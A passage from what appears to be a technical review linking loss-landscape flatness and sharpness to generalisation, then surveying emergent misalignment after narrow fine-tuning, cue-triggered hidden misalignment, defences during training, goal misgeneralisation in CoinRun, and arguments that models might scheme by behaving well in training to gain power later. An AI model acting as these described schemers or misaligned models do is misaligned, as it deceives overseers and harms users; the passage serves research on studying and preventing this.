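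where p is the probability the network gives a class and φ is the vector of features. At a minimum, an l2 perturbation of size δ raises the loss by at most

δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

Here L limits how fast the features can change with the input, r is the smallest length of a feature vector, and k and m are the dimensions of the last weight matrix. Lower sharpness shrinks only the first term. Even with κ = 0, the guarantee covers a limited distance, and it becomes very weak if small input changes can move the features a long way.

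The formula for κ also shows why confidence looks like flatness. With two classes, the sum of p(1 − p) is 0.18 when the network gives one class a probability of 0.9, but 0.002 when it gives that class 0.999, whether or not that class is correct.

Walter and colleagues followed l∞ attacks on a ResNet-18 step by step. Sharpness rose, peaked near the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, and then fell almost to zero as the attack pushed the image deep into the wrong class, so the finished adversarial examples lay in very flat regions. An engineer who treated low sharpness at an input as a sign of a trustworthy answer would accept them.

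Another experiment varied sharpness without retraining, by multiplying the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the loss much flatter around correctly classified images. As an attack progressed, the loss of the flattest networks barely changed at first, then rose sharply. But such scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, so the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class also stayed the same. Together with the rescaling by Dinh and colleagues, this shows that lowering measured sharpness is not enough to make a network more robust. Training methods that seek flatness may still help by changing the function the network computes.

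### Comparisons of many networks

The evidence that flatness predicts test accuracy once looked strong. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared many proposed predictors of generalisation on small convolutional networks and found that measures based on sharpness had the highest correlations. Dziugaite and colleagues objected that averaging over many training settings can hide the settings in which a measure fails.

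Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on larger and more modern networks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower. They examined four collections:

- **56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet.** Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was near zero or negative.
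- **72 image classifiers based on CLIP**, a model pretrained on images and captions. Sharpness did not identify the best networks on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On drawings, sketches and unusually hard photographs, flatter networks did worse.
- **50 copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds.** All were about equally good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of sentences built to expose shortcuts, their accuracy ranged from about 5% to 55%, yet the correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.
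- **400 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to at most 1% training error.** Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), flatter ones usually did better. Across all the ResNets, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure corrected for confidence. For transformers it fell as low as −0.68.

The learning rate explains part of this. Higher rates tend to give flatter solutions, and they often improve accuracy as well when training starts from random weights. In fine-tuning, however, a high rate can destroy useful features from pretraining, so the flatter CLIP networks had also lost more of those features. Sharpness may therefore mainly reflect the learning rate.

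The BERT result matters most when choosing between networks that score the same on a standard test. As in D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the copies of BERT had equal scores but behaved very differently on unusual inputs, and measuring their sharpness would not have revealed which ones relied on shortcuts.

Andriushchenko and colleagues use a simple model to show why no single sharpness measure predicts generalisation in every setting. The model's output is β·x, where each βᵢ is the product of two trained weights. With uncorrelated inputs and suitable scaling, average-case sharpness equals the l1 norm of β and worst-case sharpness equals its l∞ norm. A small l1 norm is a good sign for generalisation if only a few inputs matter, while a small l∞ norm is a better sign if most of them do. By the dual-norm argument, average-case sharpness also gives the model's sensitivity to l∞ perturbations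 of the input, and worst-case sharpness gives its sensitivity to l1 perturbations.

A more recent comparison found that better networks were often sharper. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from ten sets of starting weights, with and without common methods for improving generalisation. Their sharpness measure is closely related to Walter and colleagues' κ, and lower values mean flatter solutions.

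| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0 | 58.6 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 58.6 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 75 |
| Random rotation and cropping | 88.6 | 68.8 | 2,903 |
| Rotation and cropping with SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 4,971 |

The most accurate network was more than 100 times as sharp as the baseline. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, with an average gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 18.6 for the baseline. Sharpness alone did not help, since weight decay increased it without improving accuracy.

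Confidence probably explains part of this pattern. The baseline classified essentially all its training images correctly, and a network that is almost certain about every training image has a low κ whether or not it generalises. Confidence may also help explain why SAM increased sharpness here but greatly reduced it in Chen and colleagues' networks, where the measure was the largest Hessian eigenvalue. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest instead that the better networks had learned more intricate decision boundaries. In a toy task with two rings of points, moving the rings closer together made the solutions sharper, although every network still classified all the test points correctly.

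### Flatness in language models

Research on language models has focused on what happens when later training changes the weights. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on simplified datasets until they all reached the same, lowest possible pretraining loss. The flatter models still did better on later tasks. Liu and colleagues also proved that the noise in SGD favours flatter solutions in their setting.

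Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied how much a model loses of what it learned in pretraining when engineers fine-tune it. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the pretraining loss rises by about

½‖Δ‖² × (curvature in the direction of Δ)

so a flatter model should forget less for the same amount of movement. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with AdamW, with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on code, mathematics, instructions and music. In one comparison, a model with 60 million weights learned to write code. At equal fine-tuning loss, its pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 after pretraining with AdamW alone and by about 0.1 with SAM. The advantage remained between models with equal pretraining loss, so SAM was not simply stopping at an earlier stage of learning.

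Engineers can get a similar benefit without SAM by using a higher peak learning rate, or by shortening the period at the end of pretraining when they gradually lower the rate. For the 60-million-weight model, spending 20% of training on this period gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes the same trade-off in its experiments, where noisy training was associated with wide basins and less noisy training with deeper ones with lower loss.

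Watts and colleagues also found the effect in a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They trained it on 50 billion more with SAM. It then lost 31% less of its benchmark performance after fine-tuning on mathematics than it did with the standard recipe, and 40% less when they compressed its weights to four bits each. A developer who chose between base models by pretraining loss alone could miss this advantage, because SAM's pretraining loss was similar or slightly worse.

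There is less evidence on flatness in the later stages of training. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had barely examined the link between sharpness and generalisation for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) applies SAM to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Such training tends to concentrate a model's output on a narrow range of answers, and the paper reports that SAM reduces this tendency.

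Sharpness most directly measures stability to changes in the weights, and resistance to forgetting is this kind of stability. A network that resists forgetting may still be unstable on unusual or hostile inputs, and it could retain unwanted behaviour as well as useful abilities. For instance, after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, a broadly harmful solution can be more stable than one that is harmful only on that task.

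## Language models whose fine-tuning generalises in unwanted ways

When a company fine-tunes a language model for a specialised task, many solutions usually fit the training examples, and some of them change the model's answers to unrelated questions. In the best-studied case, called emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model give harmful answers on many other subjects.

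### Training a model to write insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asked for help and received code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out tasks. It also answered unrelated questions by asserting that AIs should enslave humans, offering illegal advice or praising Nazi ideology.

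To measure this, they asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled many answers. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out incoherent answers. About 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the unmodified GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) use the same questions in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, and count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

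These rates depend heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the experimenters picked the eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, only about 6% of answers were misaligned.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code with an explanation that the user wanted it for a purpose such as teaching. None of these models became misaligned in a similar way. The models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but they gave few harmful answers to innocent questions. The original insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intent the examples imply, since someone who gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user is probably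 malicious.

At least two kinds of solution fit the 6,000 examples. In a narrow solution, the model writes insecure code when a user asks for code and otherwise behaves as it did before. In a general solution, the model becomes harmful on most subjects, including code. Every training example is a coding task, so the loss gives little direct evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Which solution a developer gets depends on the implicit bias of the whole fine-tuning procedure, including the starting model, the loss and the optimiser.

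### Why the general solution is easier to reach

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two kinds of solution in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (ICLR 2026). Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. To get a narrow one, they added a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities have moved. According to a summary by Kaczér and colleagues, the general solution needs a weight change with a smaller norm and is more stable. When the narrow solution is trained a little further without the penalty, the misalignment spreads again.

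A toy model with two weights shows how a smaller change to the weights can have broader effects. Suppose an answer's harmfulness is 3u + mv, where m is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others, and both weights start at zero. The weight u controls a general tendency towards harmful answers, and the factor of 3 makes that tendency easy to strengthen. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises harmfulness to 1 on medical questions, so 3u + v = 1. The table compares three exact solutions to this equation.

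| Solution | (u, v) | l2 norm of the change | Harmfulness on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | (0, 1) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gradient descent on squared error | (0.30, 0.10) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Sign descent on squared error | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.35 | 0.75 |

A strong penalty on changes to the other answers keeps u at zero, leaving only the narrow solution. If the loss never quite reaches zero, as with the losses used for language models, the weights keep moving after the penalty is removed. Gradient descent then raises u three times as fast as v, and the harm spreads again. In this example, the optimiser affects how far the harm spreads, but neither optimiser finds the narrow solution without the penalty. Real fine-tuning involves far more than two weights, so we can't infer the size or direction of the effect there from this example.

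Some evidence suggests that language models contain a general tendency of this kind. Betley and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers identified a "toxic persona" feature inside GPT-4o. Training on insecure code strengthened the feature, which then became active on questions unrelated to code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), however, finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. Its experiments produced misalignment, but the results were very sensitive to minor properties of the training data.

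Soligo and colleagues' main comparison is between training with and without the penalty, so it cannot show the effect of changing the optimiser. If the general solution is also the flatter one, training with methods such as SAM might be more likely to reach it.

### Twenty-nine learning-rate schedules

A learning-rate schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Raising the rate again partway through might move the weights from one valley of the loss to another, where the solution could be narrower. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on risky financial advice.

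*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports results for 29 learning-rate schedules, including cosine decay with and without restarts, and schedules in which the rate rose and fell in cycles. The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had a lower training loss than the other and still gave better-aligned answers, but they found no clear case.

The largest advantage of this kind was smaller on tests with more questions. On a 100-point harmlessness scale, it was 17 points on 24 standard questions, 4 points on 200 general questions and 2 points on 320 questions from a harmfulness benchmark. Twenty-nine runs form 406 pairs, so a search for the largest gap will find a sizeable one by chance if the test is small.

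The training loss predicted the alignment scores much better than the schedule did. Runs that fitted the risky advice more closely tended to give worse answers elsewhere. On the 320 questions, the correlation between the loss and the alignment scores was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the score used.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the schedules may never have reached different valleys, and their loss curves did end up close together. The test used one model and one dataset, and trained only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. It varied the schedule but not the optimiser, so it cannot show whether another optimiser would find a narrower solution.

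### Does misalignment come from training too long?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A judge scored the completions from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a difference between the copies' scores as emergent misalignment only if it was statistically significant.

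GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so with both random seeds. Both are among the largest of the 12. Three more models became misaligned with one seed. Larger models tended to show larger effects (a correlation of 0.67), although this depends mostly on the few models with more than about 200 billion weights.

The low count is due more to the insecure code than to the models, since other studies found high rates in models of modest size after training them on bad advice. The table gives the share of misaligned answers, except for Llama-3.3-70B trained on insecure code, where Schreiber and Goldstein found no significant increase over the copy trained on secure code. The Qwen figures come from Kaczér and colleagues, and the figure for Llama on risky financial advice comes from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation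 without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

| Model | Insecure code | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 20% to 26% (medical, legal, security) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4% | 35% to 41% (medical, legal, security) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | no increase | 41% (financial) |

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved checkpoints during the 40 or so steps of training. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure-code and secure-code copies did not differ significantly. By then the models had learned 93% of the coding task on average. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this checkpoint was step 8 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned only 75%. They conclude that misalignment comes mainly from continuing to train after the model has learned the task, and recommend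 stopping early.

Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic, doubting that early stopping would be a simple remedy, because of what they saw when they checked a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model every ten steps. Its misalignment began to stand out after about 40 steps, later than its skill at writing insecure code, but both then kept growing. The skill came first in both studies, but their results differ on how much of it remained to be learned once misalignment began.

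The evidence for a safe stopping point is weaker than the 93% figure suggests, because a difference can be large without being statistically significant. For example, one DeepSeek base model counted as unaffected with one seed despite a difference of 1.34 points, while 1.02 points in Qwen3-235B counted as misalignment. Hostile prompts also brought out about as much misalignment in an early-stopped Qwen3-235B as in the fully trained one. Early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1, however, did no worse than the copy trained on secure code.

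Early stopping failed when Schreiber and Goldstein trained the models on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping at least 90% of task performance. Bad medical advice is close to what the test measures, since many of its sentences concern harm and safety. This may also explain the strong link Zhang and colleagues found between training loss and misalignment in their experiment on financial advice.

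Lowering the learning rate can reduce misalignment when a company offers fine-tuning without access to checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the coding task. They tried no other reduced rate for this model. Their comparisons of stopping points and learning rates do not isolate the effect of the optimiser.

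### The data and the training objective

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied how far misalignment spreads from different kinds of bad examples. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned a model on each of the 12 combinations and tested each model on all 12. Misalignment spread more easily to other subjects than to other tasks. For instance, a model trained on bad medical advice tends to be more misaligned when giving financial advice than when summarising medical text.

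They also examined distillation, in which a "student" model learns from a "teacher". The teacher here was a misaligned copy of the same model, and the prompts were harmless. They compared three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the student learns to reproduce answers written by the teacher.
- In off-policy distillation, the student sees the same answers but also matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token.
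- In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each token the student chose.

For the first two methods, a filter removed misaligned answers from the teacher's output. The table shows the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.1-8B students, averaged over four teachers, each misaligned in a different way. The teachers themselves averaged 83.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's rate before this training was 6.7%.

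| Method | Trained on varied everyday prompts | Trained on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Off-policy distillation | 71.5% | 31.8% |

Misalignment passed to the student model even when the student trained only on text it had written itself. This extends an earlier result in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, where a misaligned teacher passed on misalignment through number sequences, even after the experimenters had removed numbers with bad associations such as 666. In both cases, a developer who checks only the content of the training text could miss the problem.

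Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's effect from the data's by having one model write the answers and another supply the probabilities. With Qwen3-14B, students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers about 52% of the time, whichever of two misaligned models had written the text. For students of a teacher misaligned on sports summaries, the rates were 13% and 16% on the same two sets of text. The choice of prompts still mattered, as the mathematics column of the table shows.

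Askin and colleagues used the same prompts, batch size and number of steps for all three methods, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. The experiment varied the training objective and the source of the text but did not compare optimisers, so it cannot show their effect.

### Defences during training and what they cost

A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could change the training procedure to prevent emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways of doing so:

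- **Distance penalties.** One adds λ times the KL divergence from the original model to the loss. Another penalises the squared l2 distance between the two models' internal activations.
- **Steering.** During training, the method adds a vector associated with "evil" answers to the model's activations. The weights then have less need to move in that direction to fit the bad examples. After training, the vector is no longer added.
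- **Inoculation prompting.** Each training example begins with an instruction to be malicious, so that the model may link the bad behaviour to the instruction. Normal use omits it.
- **Mixed-in data.** Harmless conversations equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data go in among the bad examples. They are either random or selected. The selection favours answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

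The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B over four datasets of bad examples (code, legal, medical and security). Lower is better in the first two columns. The last column measures whether the model still learned the narrow task, so a defence that leaves this score unchanged has interfered less with training.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained field |
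|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Activation-distance penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| Random mixed-in data | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| Selected mixed-in data | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

Selected data came closest to producing a narrow solution. The model learned the bad behaviour in the field it was fine-tuned on as well as it did without a defence, but rarely showed it elsewhere. On the 32-billion-weight version of the model, the same 5% of selected data was less effective with the three advice datasets, where 4% to 8% of general answers were still misaligned.

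The KL penalty and steering can also obstruct harmless training. Kaczér and colleagues built an arithmetic task that swaps the meanings of symbols, so a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the altered versions, but with the KL penalty accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty discourages any large change from the original model, even a useful one. It did not hurt performance on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese.

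Steering did well on both of these tasks but badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Without steering, this training raised accuracy on school mathematics from 66% to 91%. With the steering vector at the strength used in the table, accuracy ended at 38%. Mixing in data did not slow learning in the same experiment.

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples using a memory-saving 8-bit version of AdamW. The defences they compared changed the loss, the data or the activations. They used the same optimiser throughout, so the results cannot show the optimiser's effect. Most results also come from a single run, so small differences between the defences may be due to chance.

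### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

A model can pass the standard questions and still behave badly when a prompt resembles its bad training examples. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But when they asked for the answers as a Python string, as if they were part of a program, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned with just 20% insecure code in the training examples.

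In another experiment, one in five training examples was a fish recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

This affects how to interpret earlier results on mixed-in data. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure code before emergent misalignment appeared. Dubiński and colleagues found it with only 5%, but they used cues from the training data to elicit it. Kaczér and colleagues include some questions in a coding format, which partly test for the effect of such cues after training on insecure code, but they include no comparable cues for the legal, medical and security datasets.

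Inoculation prompting has a similar weakness, because the instruction to be malicious becomes a cue for misalignment. Harmless instructions with similar wording can also become cues, even if they mean the opposite. The educational version of the insecure-code data, which had seemed safe in the original experiment, also produced misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the question mentioned an educational purpose.

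Researchers disagree about how easily further training repairs a misaligned model. Askin and colleagues found that training on aligned examples from almost any one of their 12 combinations reduced misalignment to near zero. *An Emergent Mirage* at first found equally fast repair, but traced most of it to the aligned and misaligned responses differing in length. With responses of equal length, the models could again go back and forth between alignment and misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on up to 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code and could still bring out misalignment with coding cues. A model that seems fully repaired when tested on broad questions may therefore still be misaligned when given certain cues.

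Dubiński and colleagues varied the data, the order of training and the prompts but not the optimiser, so their results cannot show whether another optimiser would make the cues less effective.

### Losing safety training through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. This is hard to prevent by filtering out toxic text, because the examples contain none. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Fine-tuning examples that resemble the safety data may also override the safety training.

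Emergent misalignment could be an extreme form of the same erosion, but Betley and colleagues found evidence that this is not the full explanation. They trained a base model, which had not yet been trained to be safe or follow instructions, on insecure code. It gave many misaligned answers when they embedded the questions in a programming task, while a copy trained on secure code did not. The exact rates are uncertain because a harmful answer written as code can be hard to distinguish from the insecure code the model had learned to write.

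Zhang and colleagues' comparison also suggests that erosion of safety training is only part of the cause. They scored misaligned models and the corresponding pretrained model on the same questions, and the scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3, so the misaligned models had not simply returned to their state before safety training.

Some of the settings that go with an optimiser affect how much safety a model loses. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on small sets of harmless but unusual examples. Harmfulness rose to a plateau once the learning rate exceeded 0.00005, and tended to peak at batch sizes between 10 and 20. It was also highest with 50 to 100 examples and fell as the set grew, so a very small dataset is not necessarily safe. These comparisons did not vary the optimiser, so they cannot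 show what would happen with a different one.

The first few steps of fine-tuning can be especially risky. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) describes a fine-tuning method that restrains how far the model moves from its safety-trained version. At the start the model is identical to that version, so the restraint has no effect on the gradient, and a large step could damage the safety training before the restraint takes effect. The method therefore raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. All of the paper's fine-tuning experiments used AdamW, so they cannot show how much the benefit of this warm-up depends on the way AdamW takes its first steps.

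Another approach is to limit the share of prompts on which fine-tuning makes the model less safe, as *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes. Developers often add a safety loss to the fine-tuning loss and minimise a weighted sum of the two, but this controls only average safety. In a test of 1,000 prompts, slight improvements on 990 can offset complete failures on the other ten. The share of less safe prompts changes in jumps, which gives the optimiser no useful gradient, so the method instead limits a smooth quantity that is never smaller than the share.

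## The argument that training performance cannot reveal a model's goals

Some fine-tuned models pass standard tests and then misbehave after a cue, so good behaviour in one setting may tell a developer little about another. Some safety researchers make a broader argument, which applies underspecification to goals. It has five steps:

- Models with different goals can behave alike throughout training.
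- Models that behave alike get the same loss or reward, so the loss does not choose between them.
- The bias of the training process therefore determines which one training produces. This bias comes from the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.
- Researchers understand this bias poorly.
- Good behaviour in training is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave elsewhere.

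### Goals that earn the same reward

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers trained networks that search through possible plans and pick the ones that score highest on some internal criterion. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its criterion the mesa-objective. The base objective is the loss or reward that engineers use in training. The mesa-objective is whatever criterion happened to produce good results in training, rather than one that someone wrote, so it can differ from the base objective.

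Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned if its goal agrees with the base objective on the training data but not in all other situations. They say the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are "very poorly understood".

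*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous if two goals lead to the same behaviour in it but to different behaviour elsewhere. According to a lemma in the paper, if the environment is ambiguous between the training goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that competently pursues the other goal on new inputs. The lemma does not establish how likely this is, which depends on the bias of the training process.

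### A coin that is always in the same place

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced such a case in CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the levels varied but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

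They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through a level:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible reward functions R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over fixed rules d for choosing actions

Here η is the prior probability of each reward function or rule. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it gets little reward in the new setting and p_agent is larger than p_device on average, which means that pursuing some goal explains its path better than following a rule with no goal.

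CoinRun meets the argument's opening condition exactly, because running right and seeking the coin earn the same reward on every training level. A fully trained agent's reward therefore cannot show which of the two goals it learned. The rewards may still differ earlier in training, since an agent can earn reward by running right before it has learned to recognise a coin. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals like running right when they are simpler than the intended goal or bring reward more often.

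Agents trained from several random seeds behaved the same way, so something in the training process consistently favoured running right. The experiment does not show how much of this bias came from the optimiser.

It is less clear how well anyone could have predicted the bias. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials), so colour influenced its choice more than shape did. But Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually had more influence in their mazes, so a rule of thumb from one set of mazes would have given the wrong prediction in the other.

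The agent's performance in training was poor evidence of what it would do when the coin moved, and even its test score could be mistaken for partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), a repeat of the experiment, the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent mostly picked up coins that happened to be in its way, and its slightly higher score may only mean that it was better at staying alive.

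When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. These changes work because they make the two goals earn different rewards, so training can favour one over the other.

A few such examples are not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location no longer always led it to the cheese. Engineers also have to think of an alternative goal before they can separate it from the intended one. That is easy when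 the intended goal is to reach a coin, but a language model's behaviour might fit many goals that nobody has thought of.

### Models that would behave well on purpose

More varied training cannot show which goal a model has if the model behaves well in order to get through training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a model a schemer if it understands how it is being trained and performs well so that it, or other AIs, can gain power later. His personal estimate is that standard training methods would produce a schemer about 25% of the time, if the model is goal-directed, aware of its situation and somewhat more capable than humans. He thinks shorter tasks or more adversarial training could lower the risk.

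In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger imagines training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In the coin example, three kinds of model would remain. The first has the goal of getting the coin. The second has the goal of doing whatever its developers want, and works out that they want it to get the coin. The third has some other long-term goal, and gets the coin so that training won't change that goal. All three get the same reward, so any prediction about which one training produces must be based on the inductive bias of the training process.

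One argument predicts scheming from the number of goals that could motivate it. A model that does well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, but almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, whether it concerns paperclips, staples or happiness. Most of the goals that fit the training data therefore belong to schemers, so we should expect a schemer. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts it, because training may strongly favour some models over others. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the number of remaining goals, 100 steps could cancel that advantage, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version, which is only that there are many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless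 there is a strong reason to exclude it.

Another prediction relies on simplicity. Hubinger pictures a model as a store of knowledge about the world, a procedure for planning and a goal. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning, so they differ only in how long a description their goal needs. A model whose goal exactly matches its developers' has to store a full description of that goal. A schemer can store something as short as "gold coins in the long term" and work out what the developers want whenever it needs to. This difference in length grows as the developers' aim gets more complicated.

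However, the schemer needs more computation, because it has to reason from its own goal to the behaviour that training rewards. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, because every capable model has to represent concepts such as honesty anyway, and an honest model's goal only has to point to one of them. The extra reasoning might also lower the schemer's reward, in which case the models would differ in loss after all. Developers could make the extra reasoning a greater disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

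The counting and simplicity arguments are about finished models, but the path of training may matter too. In Hubinger's account, a model first learns rough substitutes for the intended goal, such as "go right", and later learns how its training works. Perfecting the substitutes would take many corrections, with diminishing gains. Extending the goal from getting coins in this episode to getting coins for ever might be a much quicker way to reach high reward, because the model would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards.

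Carlsmith's main doubt about this account is that gradient descent works in small steps. It can make a change only if small steps towards it already raise the reward, and making the model's interest in coins slightly more long-term may not. He also takes seriously another path, in which a model acquires an ambitious long-term goal by accident, much as the CoinRun agent acquired "go right", and starts scheming once it understands its situation. This avoids the problem of small steps but does not explain why training would produce a goal that extends beyond the current episode.

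### Whether counting would also predict overfitting

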